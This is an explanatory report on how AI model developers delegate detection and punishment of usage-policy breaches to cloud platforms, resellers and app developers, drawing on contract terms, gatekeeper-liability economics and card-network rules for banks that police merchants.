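# Delegating misuse enforcement to cloud platforms, resellers and app developers that supply AI models

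## How AI models reach users through other companies

In delegated enforcement, one company writes the rules for using an AI model and another detects, investigates or punishes breaches. It exists because many people who use a model never deal with the company that trained it. Someone who types a question into a bank's help page or a homework app may get the answer from Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT without knowing it, and Anthropic or OpenAI may not know who that person is.

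The supply chain runs from the model developer, which trains the model and writes a usage policy (its list of forbidden uses), to the end user, whose request the model answers. Any company in between is an intermediary. A cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry or Google's Agent Platform, sells access to models alongside storage and computing. A reseller buys access and sells it on, and resellers that offer many developers' models through a single account are often called aggregators. An app developer builds a product on the model and deals with its users. Many chains are shorter, since OpenAI and Anthropic also sell directly to app developers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider supply chain that includes chip makers and data suppliers, and notes that one company can have several roles. Google, for instance,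 trains its own models and also sells Anthropic's.

### One request, and the contracts behind it

Suppose a parcel company runs a customer-service app on Claude, which it buys through Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). When a customer asks where a parcel is, the company's server adds the tracking record and some standing instructions, such as "answer only questions about deliveries", and sends everything to Bedrock using the company's AWS credentials. AWS checks the credentials, runs Claude on machines it manages, meters the traffic for billing and returns the answer to the server, which shows it to the customer.

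So AWS receives traffic from an account in the parcel company's name, and doesn't learn who the parcel company's customer is unless the company included that in the text. Anthropic ordinarily gets none of the text. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, hosting on Bedrock gives Anthropic no access to what Bedrock customers send or receive, except for certain models that Anthropic designates.

The customer has a contract with the parcel company (the app's terms of service) but none with AWS or Anthropic. The parcel company has contracts with both. It accepted the AWS contract when it opened its account. AWS sends the invoice, but according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock, and anyone who uses the model agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms by doing so. Anthropic and AWS also have an agreement with each other.

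Other models are sold under different terms. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, with Alibaba's licences as extra terms. For Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, Microsoft's *Model Specific Terms* make xAI a "third-party beneficiary" of the customer's contract, which lets xAI enforce its usage policy against a customer who never signed anything with it. A US government agency that buys Claude through the reseller Carahsoft places the order with Carahsoft, but the purchase is subject to Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic's usage policy still applies to the agency and its users.

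### How the developer's rules get to the end user

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its models, including cloud customers, customers of authorised resellers and the end users of other companies' products. But the policy does not bind people who never agreed to it, and an end user, such as a parcel company's customer, may have no agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic can apply its rules to those users only through contracts that other parties have accepted.

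Anthropic's August 2025 commercial terms for Bedrock incorporate the usage policy by reference, making it part of the contract even though it is a separate document. The terms allow "Customer and its Users" to use the service only in compliance with the policy. If a user breaks the policy, Anthropic may suspend the parcel company's access. The parcel company is responsible for its users' breaches even if its own terms of service don't prohibit them, so it has a strong reason to include matching rules.

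AI developers' terms differ in how much responsibility they give customers for their users' compliance. In its March 2024 terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) asked customers only to use "reasonable efforts" to make their users comply. OpenAI's Services Agreement makes customers responsible for everything end users do through their applications and forbids customers to allow breaches of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Service terms* of November 2026 go further for one feature, which creates synthetic voices from a text description. They require customers to impose specific requirements on end users, such as clear disclosure that the speech comes from AI.

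The cloud provider adds its own rules. Under AWS's Customer Agreement of June 2026, customers are responsible for their end users' compliance and must immediately suspend any end user whose violation they become aware of. That clause does not require them to look for violations. AWS's Responsible AI Policy also covers other developers' models, and forbids customers to "facilitate or allow others" to use them for purposes such as intentional deception or unlawful tracking.

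Three sets of rules can therefore apply to a single request. Asking the delivery assistant for help with a history essay breaks only the parcel company's rule. Asking it for a text message telling strangers that their parcel is on hold until they pay a small fee at a link breaks the parcel company's rule, AWS's ban on deception and Anthropic's ban on phishing, which is the use of fake messages to steal money or passwords. *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide for public-sector customers by two AWS engineers, warns that developers' restrictions on uses such as law enforcement and surveillance differ from model to model, and advises reading the developer's policy before starting engineering work on its model. A cloud customer has to satisfy every set of rules at once, since Anthropic's terms also require compliance with the cloud's policies.

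Companies at the end of the supply chain can pass on their suppliers' rules as little more than links. The software company Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026) is a table of links to the policies of Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS, the suppliers behind its AI features. The *AI Policy* of Oxen.ai, which offers models from many developers, lists five Anthropic documents for Claude on Bedrock. For DeepSeek's freely downloadable model, it adds only the MIT License, a short open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Such links may be enough to make a contract binding, but few end users are likely to read them.

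### What counts as misuse

Anthropic's policy has fifteen headings of outright prohibitions. The ones that matter most for delegated enforcement are these:

- fraud, including scams, phishing and forged documents
- cyberattacks, such as writing malware or breaking into systems without the owner's permission
- help with weapons, from explosives to biological agents
- sexual abuse imagery of children, including imagery that AI generates
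- access from countries where the developer does not offer its service
- distillation without permission, in which someone harvests a model's outputs to train another model

Unauthorised resale is a breach as well, and it makes the others harder to trace.

These kinds of misuse leave different evidence. Abuse imagery can be identified from the image itself. Probing a network for weaknesses could be a crime or a paid security test. Anthropic's policy allows the test, so whether the request is a violation depends on whether the network's owner agreed to it, which the text may not show. Access from a barred country may not show up in the text either, because the violation depends on the user's location. A distillation campaign can consist of many thousands of requests that are each ordinary on their own.

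Fraud and distillation also have different victims. Distillation hurts the model developer, so the developer has a commercial reason to act against it. It lacks that reason for fraud such as fake delivery notices, which hurts people outside the supply chain.

### Five tasks that different companies can hold

Enforcing a usage policy involves five jobs, and more than one company can share them. For the parcel company's app, they are divided roughly as follows.

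| Task | Who can do it when the app runs on Claude through Bedrock |
|---|---|
| Set the rule | Anthropic; AWS and the parcel company add rules of their own |
| Detect a breach | AWS, with automated checks; the parcel company, if it monitors its chats |
| Identify the person | AWS knows the account holder; only the parcel company may know the customer |
| Cut off access | The parcel company can block one customer; AWS or Anthropic can suspend the parcel company |
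| Compensate the victim | Nobody has promised to; the victim would have to bring a claim |

Detection on Bedrock is a clear example of delegated enforcement. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated checks may look for violations of AWS's terms and the model developers' policies. When the checks flag something, AWS may email the address on the account to ask for an explanation, and it may suspend a customer who breaks the rules or does not reply. In the phishing example, that email would go to the parcel company. But AWS might never send it, because a message about a held parcel looks normal coming from a parcel company's account. The parcel company is in a better position to notice that the message is suspicious, because its customers have no reason to write delivery notices.

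Even the cloud platform's identification of its direct customers is limited. AWS's Customer Agreement requires a valid email address and a valid form of payment to open an account. Customers must also submit a one-time usage form before first using Claude. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025), a form submitted from an organisation's management account gives every other account in that organisation access to Claude. The form can give Anthropic some information about the parcel company but cannot identify that company's customers.

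AWS reserves the right to suspend an individual end user, but it would first have to tell that person apart from everyone else using the same account. If it can't, it has to cut off the whole app, including customers who did nothing wrong, so it has a strong reason to email the developer first.

The contracts settle who reimburses whom among the companies. The parcel company indemnifies both AWS and Anthropic, promising to cover their losses if an outsider sues over certain misuse by its users, though it may not be able to pay a large claim. The person who lost money to the fake delivery notice is not a party to any of these contracts. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish preventing a harm from recourse (stopping it), repair (correcting it) and reparation (compensating for it), and they list dispersed responsibility as one of the ways AI supply chains themselves cause harm. The parcel example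 supports this, since none of the companies that can stop the abuser has promised to pay the victim.

Companies divide the tasks differently depending on how a customer buys the model. In Microsoft Foundry, according to Microsoft's announcement of the service, Anthropic operates the model and processes the data, while Microsoft handles sign-in, access controls and billing. AWS also sells Claude through a second service, Claude Platform on AWS. Under AWS's Service Terms, customers' content on that service goes to Anthropic for processing outside AWS, so two AWS customers using the same model can have different companies handling their prompts.

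In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a comparable division of labour for government regulation, with companies that supply computing power acting as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They argue that these companies can tell what type of computation a customer is running, and how much, from non-confidential information, most of which they already have. This information could expose an undeclared training run for a very large model, but it would not distinguish a fake delivery notice from a real one, because that requires reading the text.

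### Why developers delegate, and the basic worry

Developers delegate partly to reach more customers. Large organisations already run their software on a cloud platform, with sign-in, permissions and budgets in place, and Microsoft promotes Claude in Foundry by saying that teams can keep these arrangements. OpenAI also supplies its models through cloud platforms. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports that Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, a restriction the two companies later dropped. OpenAI's models are now on Amazon Bedrock as well.

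The cloud platform also has an existing relationship with the customer, and can act on the payment details, account history and contact address it already holds. Legal scholars call such a company a gatekeeper, meaning a third party that can prevent misconduct by withholding something the wrongdoer needs.

AWS promises in its Customer Agreement not to access or use customers' content except as needed to provide the service or comply with the law, and not to disclose it to third parties unless the law requires it. Hospitals and banks rely on such promises when they buy. A model developer that wants their business on those terms gives up most of its ability to see how they use the model, so someone else has to monitor that use, within the limits the promise sets.

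The basic worry about delegating enforcement is that the customer pays the company that polices it. AWS charges by use, so suspending a heavy user immediately costs it revenue, while the harm from leaving that user alone falls mostly on other people. This conflict has limits. AWS loses money on abusers who pay with stolen credit cards, and it reserves the right to suspend anyone whose use could be fraudulent or expose it to liability. Anthropic also has a conflict, because it is the seller of Claude on Bedrock and earns from the same customers, so taking enforcement back in-house would not remove the problem. Anthropic does have more to lose from abuse, since its name is on the model whichever company let the abuser in.

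App developers' ability to police misuse is more in doubt than their willingness. Brown (2023) cautions in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that some companies supplying services directly to customers, perhaps small businesses, will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. The parcel company knows its customers better than AWS or Anthropic does, but it probably has nobody whose job is to read the chats.

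## When a third party should be made to prevent misconduct

The ordinary way to deter misconduct is to punish the person who commits it. In the parcel example, that is the customer who had the delivery assistant write fake delivery notices. The customer could have avoided making the request at no cost, while AWS or the parcel company would have to pay for software or staff to catch it. So in theory the wrongdoer is the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest total cost. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, accept that in an ideal world the law would hold only the wrongdoer liable.

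Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on someone who neither commits the misconduct nor chiefly profits from it, but might be able to prevent it. If the state could raise penalties at no cost and wrongdoers always responded to them, it would rarely need to hold third parties liable. But a fine deters only people whom a court can identify, reach and collect from. People are "judgment-proof" if they are too poor, too well hidden or too far away to be made to pay for the harm they cause. A scammer who has 20 in savings and causes 100 of harm can lose only 20, even if the fine is raised to 1,000. The threat of prison might deter the scammer, but only if the police can find them. Spier and Van Loo mention a case in which US prosecutors dropped charges against Russian entities because a conviction would not have led to any meaningful punishment.

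Kraakman distinguishes gatekeepers, who withhold their own cooperation, from whistleblowers, who tell someone else, such as the police, and rely on them to prevent the misconduct. Cloud platforms are better placed to be gatekeepers. AWS can suspend a customer without revealing any of that customer's prompts, but reporting the customer to Anthropic could mean disclosing content that AWS has promised to keep private. However, if AWS suspends a scammer without telling anyone else, the scammer can open an account with another company, which has no warning.

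### Kraakman's four conditions, applied to AI intermediaries

Kraakman expected gatekeeper liability to work where four conditions hold:

- the misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter it
- the third party lacks sufficient reasons of its own to prevent it
- the third party can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go
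- legal rules can induce the third party to detect it at reasonable cost

Penalties work against some kinds of misuse better than others. A company that distils Claude to build a competing product may have offices, assets and a reputation to lose in a lawsuit, while a scammer with a throwaway email address has none of these. Liability also has little effect on an intermediary that can't pay. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can pay, but a two-person app developer usually can't, and a reseller that trades under a false name may be as hard to find as the scammer.

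Cloud platforms have little reason to prevent fraud, because the victims are seldom their customers. Spier and Van Loo argue that the case for liability is strongest when the victims are "involuntary bystanders", people who could not have avoided the harm by staying off the platform. People who receive fake delivery notices are bystanders of this kind. A cloud platform has more reason to act against distillation, because it wants to keep selling the developer's models.

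Reputation could give third parties the missing incentive to prevent misconduct. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) reviews the theory of financial gatekeepers, in which an auditor with many clients has more to lose from helping one of them cheat than it could earn by doing so. Critics reply that outsiders often can't tell when a gatekeeper has failed, and that one client's fees can outweigh the risk to its reputation. The first objection applies strongly to cloud platforms, because someone who loses money to a fake delivery notice can't tell which model wrote it or which company hosted the model.

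App developers have one incentive to stop misuse that cloud platforms don't have. The parcel company pays AWS for every request, so it bears the cost when a customer uses the delivery assistant to write scam messages. That incentive disappears if an app charges its users for what they consume. A reseller that adds a margin to each request earns more from an abuser who makes many requests than from an honest user who makes few.

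Reliability is the hardest condition to meet. AWS can suspend an account quickly, but the account holder can go to another cloud platform, buy from a model developer directly, find a reseller, or download a model such as DeepSeek's and run it privately. How much a suspension prevents depends on what the wrongdoer needs. It does little to stop someone who wants a convincing fake delivery notice, because almost any model can write one. A difficult cyberattack may require one of the best models, and if only a few companies sell access to it, each of them is a more effective gatekeeper. A single app developer can prevent little, since someone banned from one homework app can sign up for another. Resellers as a group can prevent even less, because abusers can choose the most permissive one.

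Detecting misconduct costs less than it did in the early days of the internet, when asking a platform to police its users seemed impractical. Spier and Van Loo point to Facebook, which disables over a billion accounts a year, largely automatically. Automated detection works equally well for some AI misuse, but not when the text of a request gives no sign of the misuse.

By these tests, cloud platforms are plausible gatekeepers for serious misuse that depends on the best models, but weak ones for fraud that any model can assist. App developers may detect misuse that others miss, but many couldn't pay for the harm if they failed to stop it. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), which concerns corporate wrongdoing, also argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to the liability of the individuals and companies responsible deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than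 the alternatives, and that this is difficult to establish. For AI, one alternative is for the model developer to police misuse itself.

### Large companies as enforcers

The internet strengthened the case for choosing an intermediary as the least-cost avoider. It made wrongdoers more anonymous, which weakens remedies against them, but it also routed whole classes of transactions through a few identifiable companies and made monitoring cheaper for them. The law can require these companies to act once they are notified of a violation, or to refuse to deal with anyone on a list, without making them pay damages. A shared list of banned customers would address the main weakness of suspensions, which is that a scammer can move to another cloud platform.

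All of these methods work best in concentrated markets. Card networks are effective gatekeepers largely because a merchant they refuse has few other ways to take payment. The methods work worst when people can share a prohibited product directly with each other, as they did with music files and can now do with downloadable models.

Another argument is that liability adds little protection against phishing and hacking, because intermediaries already spend heavily on stopping them. This argument applies better to an email provider, whose own users receive the phishing messages, than to a cloud platform whose customers send them.

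Governments already require large companies to police others. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how US agencies have made technology companies monitor third parties for privacy violations, banks audit call centres for deceptive selling, and oil companies check offshore platform operators for environmental compliance. The companies must write inspection rights into their contracts and pressure or punish the violators they find. Van Loo argues that they have more power than traditional gatekeepers such as auditors. An auditor's main sanction is refusing to sign a report, and the client can respond by hiring another auditor. An enforcing company is usually a client of the business it polices, or at least a crucial partner, so the business can be devastated if the company cuts ties.

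A cloud platform can stop an app from working, as Facebook can, but the app developer pays the platform and can move to a competitor, much as an audit client can. Delegated enforcement in AI also generally rests on the model developer's private policy, whereas Van Loo's cases rest on a public mandate. Van Loo warns that even with a mandate, private enforcement lacks transparency and the usual forms of public involvement. He considers this approach to enforcement too new and too little studied to endorse.

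### Hua and Spier's model of platform liability

If the law makes a platform pay, it must also set the amount. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2025) addresses this question with a mathematical model of a platform, the firms that pay to use it, and the people those firms may harm. For AI, the platform can stand for a cloud platform, the firms for its account holders, and the people harmed for outsiders such as the recipients of fake notices.

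1. Some firms are harmful and the rest are safe. Each firm knows its type, but the platform does not. A harmful firm gains more from using the platform than a safe one, but it is more likely to cause harm, and the harm it can expect to cause exceeds its gain.
2. The platform sets a fee and decides how intensively to audit. More auditing catches a larger share of harmful firms, at a steeply rising cost, so it never pays to catch all of them.
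3. A firm joins if its gain is at least as large as the fee plus the damages it expects to pay.
4. The platform blocks the harmful firms it detects. The others operate, some cause harm, and a court orders the firm and the platform to pay damages that together do not exceed the harm.

If firms can pay for all the harm they cause, a harmful firm expects to lose more than it gains and doesn't join. Platform liability is then unnecessary. If they can't, the outcome depends on which type of firm would leave first as the fee rose. Let *G* be a firm's gain and *q* its probability of causing harm. The two types value access equally when the damages a firm has to pay are

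*w\** = (*G* of harmful firm − *G* of safe firm) ÷ (*q* of harmful firm − *q* of safe firm).

Above this threshold, harmful firms are less willing to pay than safe ones, so a high enough fee keeps them out. The platform may still prefer to charge a lower fee that harmful firms will pay, but liability can remove that incentive. Below the threshold, a higher fee would drive out the safe firms first. Only auditing can remove the harmful ones, and a platform with no liability won't audit because it loses a fee for every firm it blocks.

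The remedy is residual liability, which charges the platform for harm that the firm can't pay for. The right amount can be less than the whole remainder. When a platform blocks a harmful firm, it avoids damages but loses a fee. Society avoids the harm but loses the firm's gain, including the part the firm would have kept after paying its fee and damages. The platform ignores that part, so full residual liability can make it audit too much. Hua and Spier find that, below the threshold, auditing is efficient when the uncompensated harm equals what the harmful firm would have kept.

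### A worked example

This example uses assumed figures, chosen for easy arithmetic. A harmful firm gains 40 from using the platform and causes 100 of harm, but a court can collect only 20 from it. Harmful firms make up 5% of all firms, and the rest are harmless and gain 10 each. The platform charges every firm 10. An audit costs 1 per firm and catches 60% of the harmful ones.

The firm's own liability doesn't deter it, because it keeps 10 after paying 20 in damages and 10 in fees. Raising the fee wouldn't help either, because the threshold is (40 − 10) ÷ (1 − 0) = 30 and the firm can pay only 20, so the safe firms would leave first.

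Audits catch 3 harmful firms in every 100. The table gives the resulting gains and losses per firm audited.

| | Platform, no liability | Platform liable for 80 | Platform liable for 70 | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages or harm avoided | 0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Fees or firms' gains lost | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Cost of audit | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Net | −1.3 | +1.1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

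Without liability, the platform doesn't audit. If it is liable for the full residual harm of 80, it does, and society benefits because the expected social gain of 1.8 exceeds the audit's cost of 1 per firm. But liability of 80 is slightly too high. If the audit cost 2 per firm, the platform would still pay for it to save 2.1, even though society would gain only 1.8. At 70, the platform's incentive matches society's exactly. This leaves 10 of the harm uncompensated, the same amount that the harmful firm would have kept.

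The result depends heavily on the share of firms that are harmful. If only 1% were, an audit would gain society 0.36 per firm, less than it costs. With the other figures unchanged, at least 2.8% of firms must be harmful for audits to be worthwhile. A cloud platform whose customers are nearly all honest would need cheaper checks, or would have to limit expensive ones to suspicious accounts, unless the harm was much larger than 100.

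The result also depends on victims suing. If only half of them could trace the harm to the platform, its expected liability per harmful firm would fall from 80 to 40. Auditing would then save it only 0.9, so it would stop auditing. This is a serious problem for AI, since a scam message carries no sign of where it came from. Spier and Van Loo recommend damages above the victim's loss when victims don't know whom to sue. In the example, doubling the damages would restore the platform's incentive to audit, provided that the victims who can trace the harm sue.

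If a court could collect 35 from the harmful firm instead of 20, no audit would be needed, because the firm would have 5 left after damages and couldn't pay the fee.

### What the right amount of liability depends on

The example assumes that the victims are bystanders. Hua and Spier also model shopping sites, where the people at risk choose whether to buy. Buyers pay less for goods they fear are dangerous, so sellers can pay the platform less, which gives the platform some reason to audit even without liability. If buyers take all the harm into account and can see how carefully the platform audits, liability is unnecessary and can lead to wasteful auditing. If they can't see the auditing, some liability helps even when they understand the risks perfectly, because otherwise the platform could cut back on checks without losing sales.

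The right level of liability is therefore lower, or at least no higher, when victims can refuse the transaction. Someone who subscribes to an AI tutoring app has that choice, unlike the recipient of a phishing message, although few subscribers could find out how the cloud platform behind the app checks its customers.

In Hua and Spier's model, a platform whose audits sometimes block safe firms by mistake should face at least as much liability as one whose audits don't, because each mistake loses the platform a fee and so discourages auditing. Expensive lawsuits can justify higher damages, to make suing worthwhile, or no liability at all if the suits cost more than the better policing is worth. Liability can still help when platforms compete, though the best level may be lower than for a monopoly.

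Hua and Spier note that a non-refundable application fee would make it easier for a platform to keep harmful firms out. Suppose the platform in the example charged 9 to apply and nothing afterwards. A harmful firm would have a 40% chance of surviving the audit and keeping 20 after damages. That chance is worth 8, less than the fee, so the firm wouldn't apply. A safe firm would apply, because it would pay 9 to gain 10. The platform would still have to audit, or harmful firms would come back. Cloud platforms that charge only for use can't screen firms this way.

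### Honest customers who pay for other people's misuse

In the worked example, the platform absorbs the cost of liability. A reseller with a thin margin can't do that, and would have to raise its prices or close. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) shows that when gatekeepers raise their prices to cover liability, they may drive out only the law-abiding clients, because dishonest clients gain more from the service and will pay more for it. In the example, liability of 80 for 5% of firms averages 4 per firm. If the platform passed this on, its fee would rise from 10 to 14. The safe firms, which gain only 10, would leave, and the harmful ones, which could pay up to 20, would stay.

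Hamdani also argues that greater liability leads gatekeepers to monitor clients and stop misconduct, so the net effect depends on how well they can tell clients apart. An AI intermediary that can't tell them apart has reason to worry, especially about abusers who pay with stolen cards, because they don't bear the price increase.

Liability can also hurt people who benefit from a service that others abuse. Spier and Van Loo illustrate this with content that causes 40 of harm, benefits users by 15 and earns the platform 30. The benefits total 45, so the content is worth keeping, but a platform liable for the full 40 would remove it. They propose setting damages at the harm minus the benefit to users, here 25, so the platform would gain 5 by keeping the content. A model's skill at finding software flaws poses the same problem, because both attackers and the people who repair the flaws rely on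 it. Courts would struggle to estimate either the harm from attacks or the benefit of repairs.

Copyright provides some evidence of how platforms respond to liability. US law makes them liable for infringing material in certain circumstances, and Spier and Van Loo report that YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% of them automated. Liability can therefore lead platforms to police content on a huge scale. Most of these actions removed content, and critics say the system removes too much, which is the error that theory predicts. AI intermediaries would probably make more mistakes, because judging a prompt is much harder than matching a film clip against a registered copy.

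The evidence on whether liability discourages innovation is mixed. Spier and Van Loo cite research by Viscusi and Moore in which manufacturers' research spending rose with liability risk when that risk was low or moderate, and fell when it was high. They also cite a study by Galasso and Luo in which limits on damages were associated with fewer new medical-device patents. These findings count against the claim that any liability stifles new technology, but neither study examined software or intermediaries.

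### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, a platform pays for the harm however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if its precautions fell short of a standard of due care. Spier and Van Loo explain that both rules can lead to sensible precautions if courts set the damages and the standard correctly. Courts applying strict liability don't have to judge what a reasonable platform would have done, which is difficult while monitoring technology changes quickly. But strict liability also brings more lawsuits, because victims can win without showing fault. Spier and Van Loo suggest that negligence is adequate where reasonable care would prevent the harm, and that strict liability could make sense for extreme cases such as child sexual abuse material.

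In the worked example, suppose a court decides that due care means auditing every firm. A platform that doesn't audit expects to pay 4 per firm in damages, while auditing costs it 1.3, including lost fees. It therefore audits under negligence, as it does under strict liability. But 2 harmful firms in every 100 still get through. Under strict liability the platform pays 1.6 per firm for the harm they cause, and under negligence the victims bear it.

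A court's mistakes also do more harm under negligence. If the court wrongly required an audit that cost 3 per firm and caught no more misconduct, the platform would comply, because complying would cost it 3.3 and not complying would cost it 4. Society would pay 3 for a benefit of 1.8. A strictly liable platform would not buy that audit, because it would save the platform only 2.1.

The choice of liability rule also affects how many people use the platform. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) finds that negligence leads to more participation than strict liability when customers pay a positive price and the victims are bystanders, which is roughly the position of a cloud platform selling access to models. More participation also increases the total harm, so it isn't always good.

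Whichever rule applies, courts can discourage monitoring by treating it as grounds for liability. Spier and Van Loo criticise early internet cases that based liability on whether a platform had edited its content, since a platform could then protect itself by doing nothing. They argue that courts should instead consider what a platform is technically and financially able to do. If AWS's abuse checks counted against it in court, a competitor that checked nothing would face less risk of liability.

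Langenbucher argues that strict liability transfers poorly from financial gatekeepers to those that audit or certify compliance with AI law. Supporters of strict liability for financial gatekeepers point to the failures of credit rating agencies in the 2008 crisis, and usually propose limits such as a cap on damages. Langenbucher prefers accreditation, independence requirements and disclosure of testing methods, and contrasts rule-bound finance with AI, which is still in flux. Cloud platforms differ from auditors and certifiers because they don't certify anyone and can cut off access themselves, but unsettled rules are a problem for them too. Under strict liability, a court wouldn't have to decide whether AWS had been careful, but it would still have to decide whether a customer's security test was misuse.

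### When the customer's own care matters

In Hua and Spier's main model, firms are either harmful or safe. The parcel company fits neither type because it is an honest business with a dishonest customer, and the amount of harm depends partly on how well the company monitors its app.

*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) models sellers who can invest in safety, and finds that platform liability reduces that investment because a seller that bears less of the cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one. A platform in the model therefore accepts no liability if it is free to choose. Compulsory liability can help or hurt consumers. It is more likely to help when the platform faces competition, and less likely when the platform also sells its own goods, as Google does with its models, or when sellers cannot be made to pay damages.

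The last of these results seems to contradict Hua and Spier, who see judgment-proof firms as the main reason to make platforms liable. Screening accounts for much of the difference. When Zennyo lets the platform invest in screening out judgment-proof sellers, liability encourages that investment and becomes more beneficial. Both models therefore favour liability more where a platform can identify and remove bad customers, and the case for liability is much weaker for a cloud platform that can't tell an honest app from a dishonest one.

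The parcel company's indemnity to AWS could preserve some of its incentive, as the app developer, to prevent misuse. If AWS had to compensate the victims of the fake delivery notices and could recover the money from the parcel company, the company would still have a reason to monitor its chats, up to the amount it could pay. Only AWS would have a financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

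Longer supply chains also make liability harder to assign. In *Multiple Gatekeepers*, Tuch (2010) points out that theories of gatekeeper liability had overlooked that several gatekeepers, such as lawyers, bankers and accountants, often work on the same deal and depend on one another. An AI request can likewise pass through an app developer, a reseller and a cloud platform. These companies may all check too little if each expects another to catch the abuse, or may duplicate each other's checks if each is liable for the whole harm.

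## How card networks make banks police merchants

Card payments also pass through several companies that could each leave the checking to another. Visa and Mastercard deal with this by making the merchant's bank responsible for everyone below it. Their system has written rules, known fines and some measured results, so readers can see where this kind of delegated enforcement works and where it fails.

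### Who answers for a merchant

When a customer pays an online merchant by card, the merchant sends the card number and the price to its acquirer, the bank that connects it to the card network. The acquirer passes these through the network to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. If the issuer approves the payment, the money later moves from the issuer to the acquirer and then to the merchant.

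Many small merchants sign up with a payment facilitator, such as Stripe or Square, instead of dealing directly with an acquirer. The facilitator has its own contract with an acquirer and handles payments for many "sponsored merchants". Other firms, called independent sales organisations, recruit merchants on an acquirer's behalf. The acquirer remains liable for the transactions even if a sales organisation handles most of the relationship with the merchant, according to *Priceless*, a study of how sellers of counterfeit goods got paid (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012).

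Acquirers had a reason to be careful even before the networks fined anyone. If a customer disputes a payment and the merchant has disappeared, the acquirer has to cover the refund, known as a chargeback. It protects itself by charging risky merchants higher fees and temporarily withholding some of their revenue. McCoy and colleagues report that an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of its sales in fees, while a high-risk merchant might pay 10% or more. Providers commonly held back a tenth of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. This reserve partly solves the judgment-proof problem, because the money is still there if the merchant vanishes.

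### Checks before the first sale

Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), an acquirer must establish that an applicant is a genuine business. It identifies the principal owners, verifies the information they give, checks sanctions lists and confirms that the business operates legally in a country its licence covers. It also assigns a category code for what the merchant sells and searches MATCH, a shared file of merchants that acquirers have terminated. The search is also required for merchants sponsored by a payment facilitator.

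Mastercard can audit the records of these checks. If an acquirer doesn't correct faulty screening within 30 days, Mastercard can fine it up to $100,000 for each further 30 days, to a maximum of $500,000 in 12 months. It can also fine the acquirer up to $5,000 for each missed MATCH search.

Acquirers must also register merchants in riskier trades with the network. Mastercard's list includes online sellers of adult content, gambling, medicines, tobacco and cryptocurrency. For each seller, the acquirer submits every web address, a description of the products and the owners' previous ventures. An officer of the acquirer also certifies that the information is true after a "diligent and good faith investigation".

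Mastercard's *New and Updated Specialty Merchant Registration Program Fees* (2025) raised the annual registration fee from $500 to $1,000 per merchant in the United States and several other regions, starting in May 2026. It also introduced a $50,000 annual licence for any acquirer that serves these trades and, from June 2026, a charge of 2 cents plus 0.1% of the value of each transaction. Before transaction charges, an acquirer with one such merchant pays $51,000 a year, while an acquirer with 100 pays $1,500 per merchant. Banks with only a few of these merchants have a strong reason to drop them, which leaves the business to specialists.

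Visa's equivalent is its Integrity Risk Program, which replaced an earlier scheme in May 2023. The program sorts high-risk merchants into three tiers. LegitScript (2023), a company that helps acquirers vet merchants, lists online financial trading platforms, outbound telemarketing and cross-border tobacco sales in the third tier. Acquirers new to the top two tiers must have their controls assessed by someone Visa appoints, and must pass. According to G2 Risk Solutions' *Visa Integrity Risk Program*, an acquirer that took on high-risk merchants without registering itself could face fines of up to $100,000 a month.

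These rules can reach a merchant's users through a chain of contracts, much as a model developer's usage policy reaches an end user. When a bank registers an adult site that hosts other people's videos, it certifies to Mastercard that the site checks the identity and age of everyone who uploads. The site's contract with each uploader must require written consent from every person shown.

### Visa's complaint ratio

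Once a merchant is trading, a network can judge its acquirer by how many payments go wrong. The Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program does this every month for payments made without the physical card, which are mostly online. A fact sheet from Visa (2025) gives the formula:

VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

One purchase with a stolen card can count twice, because the issuer may report it as fraud and the cardholder may also dispute it. The table gives the rules that have applied since April 2026 in the United States, Canada, Europe and Asia-Pacific. The thresholds come from Visa's fact sheet and the fees from *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a help page by the payment company Checkout.com.

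| Who exceeds the limit | Ratio | Minimum reports and disputes in the month | Fee for each report or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer, "above standard" | 0.5% to under 0.7% | 1,500 | $4 |
| Acquirer, "excessive" | 0.7% or more | 1,500 | $8, for merchants at 0.5% or more |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5% or more | 1,500 | $8 |

Visa charges no fee for a first breach in 12 months. Until April 2026 the merchant threshold in these regions was 2.2%.

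Suppose an acquirer settles 2,000,000 online payments in a month and receives 7,000 fraud reports and 4,500 disputes. Its ratio is 11,500 ÷ 2,000,000, or 0.575%, which is above standard. If this isn't its first breach, it could owe $4 for each fraud report and dispute, or $46,000 for the month.

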